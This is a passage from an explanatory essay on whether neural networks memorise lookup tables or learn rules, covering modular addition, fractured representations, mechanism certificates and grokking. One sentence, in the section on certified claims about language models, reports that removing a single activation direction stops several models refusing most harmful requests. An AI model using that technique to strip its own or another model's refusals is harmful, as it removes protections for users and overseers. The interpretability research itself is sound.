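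| Left | 5 | 002 | 5 and 2: 07; 0 and 0: 00; 0 and 0: 00 | 007 |
| Left | 6 | 007 | 6 and 7: 13; 1 and 0: 01; 0 and 0: 00 | 013 |
| Left | 4 | 013 | 4 and 3: 07; 0 and 1: 01; 0 and 0: 00 | 017 |

After the right-hand column the total is 024, so the person writes down 4 and starts the left-hand column at 002. That column ends at 017, which goes in front of the 4 to give 0174, or 174. This takes 18 lookups. A list of twenty 10-digit numbers takes 600 lookups, all in the same table of 100 entries.

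Levesque argues that a person who follows Book B really is adding, even if they have never heard of addition. Yet PROC1, one of the book's procedures, is a lookup table. It stores the sum of 8 and 7 separately from the sum of 8 and 6, just as children memorise their multiplication tables. Book B therefore mixes a small table of basic sums with procedures that combine them. A trained network, including a language model, could also look up some intermediate results and compute with them.

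### How large the table inside a rule can be

Levesque's Book D uses a bigger table, 100 by 100, to work on two digits at a time. Book C uses a device that stores the sum of every pair of 10-digit numbers, which is 10^20 answers. The person using it goes through the list of twenty numbers, looks up the sum of the next number and the running total, and keeps track of the carries. Levesque counts both methods as addition. Book D's method is addition in base 100 and Book C's is addition in base 10^10, while someone who adds in binary needs only a 2-by-2 table.

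But suppose the task is only to add two 10-digit numbers, and the person gets the answer from the same device in one step. Levesque says this person is not adding, even if they have memorised all 10^20 answers. The table is the same as in Book C, so its size cannot explain the difference. He looks instead at how easily the procedure extends to other lists. Strictly, a person with Book B knows only how to add twenty 10-digit numbers. We grant them the "courtesy" of saying they can add, because a slightly longer book would let them add a list of any length. Nothing in the one-step lookup suggests how to do that.

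This criterion can give a different verdict on a larger system than on the network inside it. The storing network for addition modulo 5 looks up each answer in one step, but a simple program could use it to add longer lists by feeding each answer back in with the next number. For the list 3, 4, 4, the network gives 2 for (3, 4) and then 1 for (2, 4), which is correct. There are about 95 trillion possible lists of twenty numbers, and the program adds them all correctly using 25 stored answers. The network is still a lookup table, but the combined system adds in the same sense as Book C.

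Levesque goes further and argues that once the full table is too large to store, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and put the results together. He would call such a procedure addition, however strange it looked, if it used no outside source of information and extended easily to any list of numbers.

This depends on the procedure being right for all 10^200 lists, which nobody can check by running it. A procedure could add correctly except when all twenty numbers are the same, and return 0 in that case. It would be wrong for nearly 10^10 of the 10^200 lists, and a test on randomly chosen lists would almost certainly miss them all. So we can rule out one-step lookup when the table is too large to store, but then there are also too many answers to check. When a network is trained on every possible input, checking every answer is easy, but the table may be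 small enough for the network to store.

### Counting the bits in a table

To compare a table with a network, we need a common unit. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities. One of eight possible answers takes 3 bits, because three such choices distinguish eight cases. In general, one of *C* possible answers takes log₂ *C* bits. A table with *N* inputs could be filled in *C*^*N* ways, so an arbitrary table takes

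log₂(*C*^*N*) = *N* log₂ *C* bits.

A lookup table for addition modulo 5 has 25 entries of 2.32 bits each, or about 58 bits in total. For addition modulo 113, the table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries of 6.82 bits each, or about 87,000 bits (11 kilobytes).

How much can a network store? Morris and colleagues (2025) put the capacity of language models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A parameter is a weight or any other number that training adjusts. This is only a rough guide to a small network trained on sums, since its design and training may be quite different. Dividing the size of each table by 3.6 gives an idea of how many parameters a network would need to store it:

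| Task | Possible inputs | Bits in an arbitrary table | Parameters at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 5 | 25 | 58 | 17 |
| Addition modulo 23 | 529 | 2,393 | 665 |
| Addition modulo 113 | 12,769 | 87,087 | 24,191 |
| One of five ACAS Xu advisories at each grid point | 120 million | 279 million | 77 million |
| Sum of two 10-digit numbers | 10^20 | 3.4 × 10^21 | 9.5 × 10^20 |
| Sum of twenty 10-digit numbers | 10^200 | 3.8 × 10^201 | 10^201 |

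At this rate, even a network with a trillion parameters would be too small by a factor of nearly a billion to store the sums of two 10-digit numbers. If it added such numbers reliably, it could not be looking up every sum in one step.

Another limit does not depend on any experiment. Computers commonly store a weight in 16 or 32 bits, and a weight cannot hold more information than the bits that encode it. A network with 32-bit weights therefore needs at least 2,722 of them to store an arbitrary table of the size needed for addition modulo 113. If it has between 2,722 and about 24,000 weights, whether the table fits depends on how efficiently training uses them.

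### Why counting weights alone can mislead

*Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on how many parameters a network needs to fit a given number of examples. To fit an arbitrary set of *N* examples, a network needs roughly *N* parameters. Under certain conditions, for instance when the examples are far enough apart, roughly the square root of *N* parameters is enough.

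The square root of 12,769 is 113, so this result seems to imply that a network with little more than a hundred weights could store a table with thousands of entries. The theorems omit constant and logarithmic factors, so the true number of weights would be higher, but they would still have to store the whole table. The theorems of Yu and colleagues cover tasks with two possible answers, for which an arbitrary table with 12,769 inputs takes 12,769 bits. If 113 weights stored the table, each would have to hold 113 bits on average. This is possible in a proof, where a weight is a real number with as many digits as necessary, but not with ordinary 32-bit weights.

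A small number of parameters doesn't show that a network has learned the intended rule either. Yu and colleagues prove that for almost any source of data within the conditions they set, some network with about √*N* parameters fits all *N* training examples and still does badly on new ones. They also prove that for each such source, a fixed number of parameters is enough to fit any number of examples. A network within that limit will generalise once it has fitted enough examples, roughly the square of the limit. In general, though, no efficient algorithm can find these networks unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

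### When size rules the table out

If a network is right on every input but cannot store as many bits as a full lookup table would take, it is not using such a table. It must be exploiting some pattern in the answers, but size alone does not show whether that pattern is the one the designer intended.

The order of the two numbers doesn't matter in addition modulo 113. A network could put the smaller number first and look up the answer in a table of 6,441 pairs, which takes about 44,000 bits instead of the full table's 87,000. Or it could find the ordinary sum, which is between 0 and 224, and look up the remainder in a table of 225 entries. That table takes about 1,500 bits and, by the 3.6-bit estimate, would fit into 427 parameters. This second network has no separate entry for each pair, but like the adding network for modulo 5, it would fail on larger numbers. A network with too little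 room for the full table could also store some of the answers separately and compute the rest.

The table for the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system can take much less storage than the formula suggests. If any of the five advisories could appear at any of the 120 million grid points, the table would take 279 million bits. But "clear of conflict" fills a large part of it. If that advisory accounted for nine entries in ten, with the rest divided equally among the four turns, an efficient code would need about 0.67 bits per entry instead of 2.32, or 80 million bits in total. Neighbouring encounters also often have the same advisory, so one entry could cover a whole region. A network too small to store an arbitrary table of this size might therefore still hold a compressed version of the actual one.

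In most small tasks, the network has plenty of room for a lookup table. For example, a network for addition modulo 113 might have 226 input units, one layer of middle units and 113 output units, one for each possible answer. Each middle unit then has 339 connections. By the 3.6-bit estimate, 72 middle units are enough to hold the whole table, and 512 could hold it seven times over. Such a network may still have learned the rule, and only experiments can show whether training finds the rule when the table would also fit.

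A much smaller network would be more informative. The adding network for modulo 5 has a counterpart for modulo 113 with 226 input weights, numbered 0 to 112 for each of the two inputs, and fewer than ten others. Even if every weight used all 32 of its bits, the network would hold fewer than 8,000 bits, less than a tenth of the full table. Someone who saw it answer all 12,769 pairs correctly would know, without inspecting its weights, that it does not store each answer separately. But developers have a reason not to train networks this small because, as Yu and colleagues note, having more parameters than the data strictly require tends to help a network generalise, and those extra parameters also leave room for the table.

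## Experiments on networks with the same outputs and different workings

Their designer gave the storing network and the adding network the same input-output table. It is hard to test whether trained networks can also share a table while working differently, because the experiment needs two networks with the same outputs and a way to see what each does inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, met both requirements with networks that draw pictures.

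### One skull from two networks

Each of these networks draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture, which is therefore its complete input-output table. A middle unit also outputs one number per pixel, so the researchers can draw those numbers as a second picture that shows everything the unit does.

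The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures, each drawn by its own small network, and chose favourites. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then produced the next 15 by randomly changing the chosen networks' weights and sometimes adding units or connections. Visitors could publish a picture for others to develop further. The website set no goal. One line of descent acquired left-right symmetry between its 20th and 36th steps, later came to resemble a face, and eventually became a skull.

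Kumar and colleagues made the second network by training it to reproduce the skull picture with gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights. The evolved network's wiring is irregular, and gradient descent got stuck in all three attempts to train that wiring from random weights. They therefore rewrote the evolved network as a regular stack of layers that does exactly the same computation. They then trained a network of this shape from new random weights for 100,000 steps, using every pixel of the 256-by-256 picture at each step. Training found a different solution from the evolved network's weights, which were also possible in this shape.

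The researchers call the two pictures effectively identical but do not report the remaining difference per pixel. Training of this kind seldom reduces the error to exactly zero, so the pictures match by eye but may not match exactly. Training covered every pixel at that resolution, but the network also accepts coordinates between the pixels. It can therefore draw a finer picture, for which it had no training colours. The ACAS Xu network's training grid also did not cover its full input space.

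The networks look very different inside. The evolved one uses only 24 distinct patterns, and left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. A single unit can create symmetry by applying a bell-shaped curve to the horizontal coordinate, because the curve has the same height at equal distances left and right of the centre. Later units can build on that pattern. In the evolved network, different units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, many units show fine-grained patterns that look little like a skull, and the left and right sides don't match until the final layer.

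The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changes how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink, and the picture still looks like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and almost always breaks its symmetry. The researchers chose the published examples to show both networks at their best while being typical, and they also released the full set.

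### Fractured and entangled

Kumar and colleagues call a network's internal representation *fractured* when the information behind a single concept is split into disconnected pieces that do the same job separately in different contexts. They call it *entangled* when behaviours that ought to be independent affect one another. The trained skull is fractured because it builds its left and right sides separately. A trained copy of another Picbreeder image, an apple, is entangled because a weight that changes the apple's size also changes its stem. In the evolved apple, one weight swings the stem without changing the rest of the image.

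By these definitions, a lookup table is as fractured as possible but not entangled at all, since its entries are separate. The network trained to draw the skull is not a lookup table, since a single weight affects pixels across the picture, but it doesn't use the symmetry that a person would notice first. A network can use the same weights for many answers without using the rule that a designer would expect. Finding that many answers change together is therefore only weak evidence that the network uses that rule, as Davies's example of the brain with 100 compartments also suggested.

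The researchers found the same contrast with a butterfly and the apple. It also remained when they trained networks with a more common type of middle unit, which replaces negative results with 0. But the evidence consists mostly of looking at three pictures, and the two methods of making a network differ in several ways. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, people chose among them, and no fixed target guided the search. Breeding also changes weights at random and keeps the offspring that people like. A network whose picture was badly distorted by small changes would have left few descendants, so the process favoured the property that the weight test measures.

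Gradient descent may not be the main cause. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks to match fixed target pictures from Picbreeder. These networks had more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target matters more than the algorithm. Kumar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "conventional" gradient descent, meaning a fixed network shape trained towards a single objective.

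Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, accepts their finding and proposes that it arises because many internal encodings fit the same data, and training on prediction error does little to favor one whose parts can be edited separately. Thomas leaves experiments to future work, so the paper does not replicate the result.

### Whether large models are fractured

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same fault. Their oldest example is GPT-3, from 2020. When asked how many things a person has with 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it incorrectly answered 10 in all three. The researchers conclude that it used different procedures for counting different kinds of objects. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned one general procedure, or it may have had enough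 examples of each kind of object to learn a separate procedure for each.

In April 2025, the later model GPT-4o correctly replaced numbers at specified positions in a list all three times, but failed all three times with words in a sentence. This could again mean that the model used two separate procedures. But it may also have favored words that kept the sentence grammatical, which is not an issue in a list of numbers.

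These few trials used models that newer ones have since replaced, and they show only outputs. A model with a single counting procedure could still miscount geese if an earlier step passed it the wrong numbers. Correct answers are no better as evidence, because the network trained on the skull image gets every output right with fractured workings. Kumar and colleagues also cite researchers who looked inside a network trained on moves in the board game Othello and found many narrow rules, some for particular squares, instead of the general rules of the game.

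The skull experiment involves one network and one picture, while a large model sees many examples of the same regularity. The researchers suggest training a network to draw two skulls, then four, eight and many more, to see whether it eventually represents their symmetry once instead of separately for each side. They leave this to future work, so it is still unknown whether the result holds for large models.

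### Linear networks whose middle layer can change freely

Networks can also differ inside although all of them carry out the same simple rule. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove this for linear networks, which only multiply by weights and add. With one middle layer, the network turns an input *x* into middle values W₁*x*, and then into the output W₂W₁*x*, where W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights. Let Q be any change to the middle values that can be undone, and Q⁻¹ the change that undoes it. Replacing W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ gives

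(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)*x* = W₂W₁*x*.

Suppose the task is to return the input number, and two networks each have two middle units. Network A passes the number to its first unit and nothing to its second. Network B multiplies the number by 101 for one unit and by 100 for the other, then subtracts the second result from the first. The two networks give the same output for every possible input, even though their middle values differ.

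| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Middle units for input 3 | 3 and 0 | 303 and 300 |
| Output weights | 1 and 0 | 1 and −1 |
| Output for input 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Output if the input is 3.1 instead | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Output for input 3 if the first output weight is 0.01 too high | 3.03 | 6.03 |

An error in the input affects both networks equally, because they compute the same function, but an error in a weight damages B far more. Braun and colleagues show more generally that robustness to noise in the weights restricts what the middle layer can look like, while robustness to noise in the inputs and good performance on new inputs do not. Their simulations suggest that the same principles apply to nonlinear networks.

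The experiments compare middle layers by checking which inputs produce similar values there. One task requires the network to place items in a hierarchy. A network can do this perfectly while its middle-layer values, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. In the networks with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, the training data alone determine which inputs produce similar middle-layer values.

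The training set in this analysis is finite, while a linear network accepts infinitely many inputs. But if the training inputs vary in enough independent directions, their correct outputs determine the outputs for all other inputs. Even then, many different middle layers are possible. Network B's strange values of 303 and 300 are neither stored answers nor a sign of memorisation.

The trained skull network might likewise contain a tidy structure that appears only when its units are combined differently. Kumar and colleagues tested this by redrawing each layer along the directions in which its values vary most. The patterns looked slightly more organised, but far less so than in the evolved network. They also varied random combinations of weights instead of single weights, and the trained network's skull still became distorted. These combinations correspond to rotating the layer's axes, but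 Q can also stretch them, so the tests make a hidden tidy structure unlikely but don't rule it out.

### Two systems that the same test cannot separate

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied addition modulo 23, built two systems that behave identically in a particular test. Both consist of units that are on or off, update in steps and sometimes make errors.

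The first system is recurrent, so signals can return to where they started. Each of its four units reads the other three and should switch on if an odd number of them are on. The units do this correctly 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The second system is a chain in which each unit after the first copies the one before it with 69.7% reliability, and no signals flow back.

The experimenter sets unit 1 to the input value and reads the output two steps later, from unit 1 in the recurrent system and unit 3 in the chain. In the recurrent system, unit 1's starting state returns to it by three routes, one through each other unit. Every other unit's starting state reaches unit 1 by two routes, which cancel because adding the same value twice doesn't change whether a total is odd. The output therefore depends only on the input and random errors. In both systems, it equals the input 57.8% of the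 time for each of the 16 starting states.

The researchers calculated these probabilities exactly for all 16 states, without sampling. The match holds only for a delay of two steps, and reading the output after one or three steps would reveal a difference. Recording a single unit halfway through also distinguishes the systems, with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The researchers prove that for any recurrent network of this type and any chosen delay, there is a network without loops that behaves the same.

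He, Wu and colleagues compare the systems by integrated information, which measures how much a system loses when the connections between its parts are cut. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent system and 0 for the chain. One theory identifies this quantity with consciousness, but they take no position on the theory and use the quantity as a difficult test case for measurement.

### Thirty networks that track odd and even

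The same researchers then trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six middle units. Each network reads six binary digits one at a time and outputs after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is odd (their parity). All 30 networks get all 64 possible sequences right. Training ran for 2,000 steps with 128 examples each, which would almost certainly have covered every sequence if the examples were drawn at random.

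To find out where a network keeps the parity, the researchers copied values from one run into another. Suppose the network reads 100 in one run and 110 in another. They copy the values of some units from the second run into the first, which then continues with 010. If those units carry the parity, the network should report an odd number of 1s, because 110 and 010 together contain three. Without the copied values, it would report an even number, because 100 and 010 together contain two.

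They calculated how often this works for each of the 64 possible sets of units. The calculation covered all 512 combinations of three such strings, so these results are also not estimates from a sample. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

These numbers measure how widely each network spreads the information about parity. They don't show that some of the 30 networks use a rule and others a table. Swapping all six units replaces the network's entire memory, which has the same effect as switching to the other run regardless of how the network works. The size of the smallest set also depends on the chosen threshold. In one network, it fell from four units to three during training when a success rate crossed 90%, although all the network's answers were correct before and after. Researchers have also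 found networks that use different algorithms for modular addition, which is a larger difference than how many units carry the same information.

### What it costs to establish a claim about a mechanism

A computer can try every swap in a six-unit network, but it can't try swaps on every input that a language model accepts. Researchers studying language models therefore have to rely on a sample, which can mislead them. He, Wu and colleagues ask when a finite number of experiments can establish a claim about a mechanism. They call a procedure a certificate if its probability of ever asserting a false claim is at most α, for example 5%.

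The answer depends on a quantity they call the information distance, D\*. To find it, consider every mechanism that would make the claim false and take the one that is hardest to distinguish from the actual mechanism. D\* is the average amount of evidence per trial that separates the two, when the experimenter divides the trials among the available experiments in the best way. If D\* is 0, some false alternative gives the same results in all those experiments, or comes as close to doing so as anyone likes. A certificate will then assert the claim at most a fraction α of the time, however many trials it uses. If D\* is greater than 0, a certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs on average at least

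log(1/α) / D\*

trials, where log is the natural logarithm. The researchers prove that an experimenter can approach this minimum as α becomes very small, even without knowing the mechanism in advance.

Suppose the claim is that some set of at most three units works more than 90% of the time, and the best set actually works 94% of the time. The hardest alternative to exclude is one in which it works exactly 90% of the time. Each swap provides 0.0102 units of evidence on average. With α at 5%, log(1/α) is 3.0, so the minimum is 293 swaps. The researchers simulated the test at several success rates in one of the parity networks, each time with a 90% threshold:

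| Success rate of the best set | Minimum number of swaps | Median number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 90.5% | 21,200 | 83,700 |

Halving the distance from the threshold roughly quadruples the minimum sample size. Reducing α from 5% to 1% for greater certainty raises it by only about half.

A perfect score on a complete table has a D\* of 0 for the claim that the network does not store its answers separately, so repeating the test adds no evidence. Damage tests can provide some evidence, but establishing the claim in general requires experiments that exclude every answer-storing network the researcher considers possible. The network that is hardest to exclude determines how much testing is needed.

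### Certified claims about language models

He, Wu and colleagues applied the method to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. In one task, the model reads a sentence in which one of two named people gives something, and it has to name the other as the receiver. The researchers swapped heads' outputs between two versions of the sentence and checked whether the answer changed accordingly.

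One experiment compared the original GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in the random numbers used in training. All six got between 98.9% and 99.8% of the prompts right. At a 90% threshold, the original needed three heads to carry the answer and each of the others needed two. In one of the five, the best pair worked 97.5% of the time, and it took a median of 391 swaps to certify that two heads were enough. In another, the best pair worked 90.5% of the time and the median was 72,728 swaps. The reported size is two for both models, even though certifying it took far more swaps in the second.

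The researchers then tested seven newer models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks: naming the receiver, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. Before each test, they recorded the claim, such as "at most three heads are enough at a 90% threshold", and how many swaps they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 swaps for each. For 89% of them, the number of swaps fell within the predicted range. The 5% error limit applies to each claim separately, so a long list could include some false ones, but every certified set also passed its threshold on a fresh sample of prompts.

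Showing that no smaller set of heads is enough takes more swaps, because every such set has to be ruled out. Ruling out all single heads took about a thousand swaps or more per model, and ruling out all pairs took roughly 100,000 to 300,000. The researchers certified all 118 claims of this kind. They showed that, to recall capitals, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs exactly two heads, while two related models, one smaller and one larger, need exactly three. All three models answer at least 99.9% of these prompts correctly.

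Measuring success on a batch of prompts is less reliable than using the certificates. When the best set of heads in the GPT-2 models fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, batches of 100 prompts falsely indicated 38% of the time that the threshold was met, and batches of 2,000 did so 16% of the time. The certificates led to no false claims in 3,600 trials.

The method also works for claims that are not about heads. In five of the newer models, the researchers certified that removing one direction from each model's internal activity stops it from refusing most harmful requests. The models refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests before the removal and at most 1.4% after it.

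The prompts in all these language-model tests are samples, mostly from a few sentence templates, and the certificates don't cover other kinds of text. They also show which heads carry the answer, but not how the model arrived at it. Recalling capitals requires stored answers, since no rule leads from France to Paris, yet the method certifies small sets of heads for this task as it does for the others. To certify that a network stores its answers separately, researchers would first have to define that claim as something they can count, such as how often they can change one answer without changing any others.

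## Experiments that withhold part of the table

When a network has trained on every possible input, no unseen inputs remain to test it on. The obvious remedy is to train a second network with some entries withheld, then count how many of those it gets right.

Suppose the second network trains on every pair for addition modulo 5 except (2, 4). If it still answers 1 for that pair, it cannot have stored the answer, but the first network, which trained on all 25 pairs, may have. The test directly shows what the training procedure can produce from 24 pairs. It is only indirect evidence about the first network, which was trained by the same procedure.

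Networks trained on identical data can generalize differently, so testing one does not show how another will behave. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained five small networks on the same 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs for addition modulo 97, changing only the random starting weights. All five soon fitted the training pairs. Four eventually got at least 99% of the withheld pairs right, but the fifth had not done so after 400,000 training steps.

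### Memorisation as a difference between two chances

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures memorisation as the fall in the chance of getting an example right when that example is missing from the training set. For a training algorithm A, a training set S and an example *i* in that set,

mem(A, S, *i*) = Pr[right on *i* after training on S] − Pr[right on *i* after training on S without *i*].

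The probabilities reflect the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Feldman counts a label as memorised when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, for example 0.5.

Here are the scores of three learners for the pair (2, 4), when S is the whole table for addition modulo 5:

| Learner | Chance of being right with (2, 4) in training | Chance without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
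| Stores each pair and guesses among the five answers for any other | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Adds modulo 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stores one answer for both orders of a pair and guesses for any other | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The learner in the last row looks up answers in a table of 15 entries instead of adding. It gets (2, 4) right when that pair is withheld because (4, 2) is still in the training data. The five pairs of equal numbers, such as (3, 3), have no such partner, so only they score 0.8, and the average over all 25 pairs is 0.16. Withholding (2, 4) and (4, 2) together would reveal that this learner does not add. Which entries to withhold, and how many, therefore depends on which alternative to the rule one wants to exclude.

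The memorisation score describes a training algorithm on a data set, not a single trained network. Measuring it for every pair modulo 5 means leaving out each of the 25 pairs in turn and repeating each training run with many random starts. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 pairs. Researchers usually withhold a large share of the pairs at once and measure the gap between accuracy on the training pairs and accuracy on the withheld ones. Feldman shows that this gap equals the average memorisation score when both are averaged over random choices of the training set.

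A high score is not always a fault, because a learner has to memorise an example that nothing else in the data predicts. In one of Feldman's numerical examples, about 17% of the training examples are the only ones of their kind, and an algorithm that fails to fit the training data loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy on new inputs. Addition modulo 5 has no such examples, since every answer follows from the others once the learner has the rule.

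### How much of the table a network needs

In 2022 Power and colleagues reported that small networks trained on part of an arithmetic table sometimes get the withheld entries right only long after fitting the training entries. They named this grokking. In their original experiment, they trained on a random half of the pairs for addition modulo 97, and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) repeats this experiment.

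In a typical case from Manir and Rupa, a network trained on 20% of the same table got every training pair right by step 1,000. Its accuracy on withheld pairs stayed at about 20% for thousands of steps, then rose sharply and passed 99% at step 33,000. Guessing among 97 answers would give about 1%, so 20% is well above chance, although Manir and Rupa describe it as near chance. The 20% is more likely a result of the network's design. The network first adds the values it has learned for the two numbers, so it cannot distinguish (4, 7) from (7, 4), and about 20% of the withheld pairs have their reversed partner in the training set. While its accuracy stayed near 20%, the network was probably behaving like the learner with 15 entries.

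In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on different shares of the table for addition modulo 113. They tested the networks on the withheld pairs.

| Share of the 12,769 pairs in training | Number of pairs | Result on the withheld pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20% | 1,277 to 2,554 | No generalisation in 40,000 passes through the training data |
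| 30 to 50% | 3,831 to 6,385 | Generalisation long after the network has fitted the training pairs |
| 60 to 90% | 7,661 to 11,492 | Generalisation with no such delay |

Every network in this sweep that generalised used a version of the same addition method, which turns numbers into rotations around a circle. A network trained on all 12,769 pairs would probably use it too, but this is an extrapolation. A larger sweep could test a network trained on 99% of the table on the remaining 128 pairs, but training on the whole table leaves no unseen pairs for a test. Finding out which method that network uses requires examining its internals, as He and colleagues did for addition modulo 23.

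The result at the lower end of the sweep is less certain than it looks. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also found no grokking at 25% of the table or less, and concludes that generalisation is impossible below that point. Yet all five transformers that Manir and Rupa trained on 20% of the table modulo 97 generalised, after 32,000 to 80,000 passes through the data. *When Data Falls Short* stopped training after 15,000 to 30,000 passes, before any of those five would have generalised. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) found that the delay before generalisation grew as the share fell from 33% to 30%. The experiments differ in other ways too, but the minimum share that each reports depends at least partly on how long the researchers trained the networks.

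It is harder to judge how long to train a network when no inputs are withheld. In Manir and Rupa's example, the network scored perfectly on the training pairs from step 1,000, and only its results on the withheld pairs showed that it changed its method later. A network that trains on the whole table could go through the same change while its accuracy stays at 100%.

Training on a large share of the table does not guarantee that this stage is short. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, trained networks on 70% of the pairs modulo 113, where the sweep by Nanda and colleagues would suggest no delay. Making the random starting weights larger was enough to produce one. The networks that generalised late had learned the same features as those that generalised steadily. But a developer who stops training as soon as the network gets the whole table right might stop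 before the change has happened.

### Why the rule can win

Nanda and colleagues trained their networks with weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights to the error that training tries to reduce. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that this penalty is what favours the rule. Training minimises

error on the training examples + (α/2) × sum of the squared weights,

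where α sets the strength of the penalty. The network gives every possible answer a score and outputs the answer with the highest one. Raising the score of the right answer reduces the error even after the network has started to get that example right, but it generally takes larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a given computation, more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller weights.

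A circuit that stores answers needs more weight for every example added to the training set, while a circuit that follows the rule doesn't, because it already gets the new example right. Storage should therefore need less weight than the rule for very small training sets and more for large ones, with a critical size at which both need the same amount.

The two hand-built networks for addition modulo 5 illustrate the crossover. The storing network's squared connection weights add up to 200 when it stores all 25 pairs, an average of 8 per pair. The adding network's total is 113 regardless of how many pairs are in the training set. At the average of 8 per pair, the storing network has the smaller total for up to 14 pairs, and the adding network does from 15 pairs on. The exact crossover has no wider significance, because training could find versions of both networks with smaller totals.

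To explain the delay, the account must also assume that the network learns the rule more slowly than it stores the answers. The network first stores the answers, which brings the error close to zero. It can then reduce the total loss further by strengthening the rule circuit and weakening the stored answers. As it does, accuracy on withheld pairs rises.

Varma and colleagues tested the account on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised, and found that these networks needed larger weights to produce a given score as the training set grew. For networks that used the rule, the weights needed did not depend on the size of the training set. They also trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six ended with middling accuracy on the withheld pairs, as one would expect if neither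 circuit had displaced the other, and others generalised fully after millions of passes. These training sets hold only 12 to 16% of the table, well below the supposed minimum of 25%.

In another experiment, they trained a network on the full table and then continued training it on only part of the table. If enough pairs remained, the network still answered the removed pairs correctly at the end. Below a sharp threshold, its accuracy on them fell to almost zero. This is the closest any experiment here comes to withholding entries from a network that trained on all of them, but it doesn't show whether the network used the rule or a lookup table before the removal. If the network still gets the removed pairs right, it may have learned the rule afterwards from the remaining pairs, and if it gets them wrong, it may have had the rule and lost it. Tracking accuracy on the removed pairs from the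 moment of removal would help. If the network had stored each answer separately, accuracy should fall before any recovery, because weight decay keeps shrinking weights that the remaining examples don't need.

Varma and colleagues warn that when a task has few possible inputs, even the whole table may be too small for training to favour the rule. In a possible example reported earlier by Nanda and colleagues, networks trained on 30% of the 2,809 pairs modulo 53 never generalised at the usual strength of weight decay, but did when it was five times stronger. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a smaller table is easier to store. The effect of stronger weight decay seems to conflict with Varma and colleagues' prediction that the critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay. The result and the prediction are consistent if the networks would also have learned the rule under the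 weaker weight decay with more training.

A critical number of pairs measured on one table also cannot be applied to another. For addition modulo 401, three networks trained on 10% of the table, about 16,080 pairs, never generalised, although that is more pairs than the entire table modulo 113 contains. Three others trained on 20% generalised immediately. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) also measures a minimum share, in networks with about 12,000 parameters, and treats it as the counterpart of Varma and colleagues' critical size.

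### What later experiments correct

The efficiency account relies on weight decay, but some researchers have observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is therefore incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself may have a similar effect. In experiments by Nanda and colleagues, networks generalised only with some form of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its data in complicated ways. Weight decay led to grokking, and so did randomly switching off middle units during training, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, instead of their squares, never did.

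Manir and Rupa report that networks generalise only within a narrow range of weight decay strengths. In one experiment, all five of their four-layer networks failed to generalise. Their results give no step at which any of the five reached 99% on the training pairs, which suggests that the networks had not stored the answers either. Manir and Rupa blame excessive weight decay for this in one part of the paper, but in another they suggest that the stored answers had become too entrenched. Four-layer networks with twice as many units per layer, a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay all generalised.

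The learning rule, which determines how each unit should change and how to turn that into new weights, also affects whether a network does more than memorise. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31 on 60% of the 961 pairs. All the networks fitted the training pairs, but some learning rules led only to memorisation. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same method of addition.

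The networks differed in how many units took part in the computation. With a standard learning rule, the computation used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in a layer. When Sager and colleagues changed the rule so that every unit received an equally strong learning signal, the computation used about 254. The overall size of the weights stayed nearly the same, so efficiency does not determine how widely a network spreads its computation. Networks that used more units coped better when the researchers deleted some at random. Two networks can therefore add in the same way but give different results in a damage test.

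### A preference for simple tables

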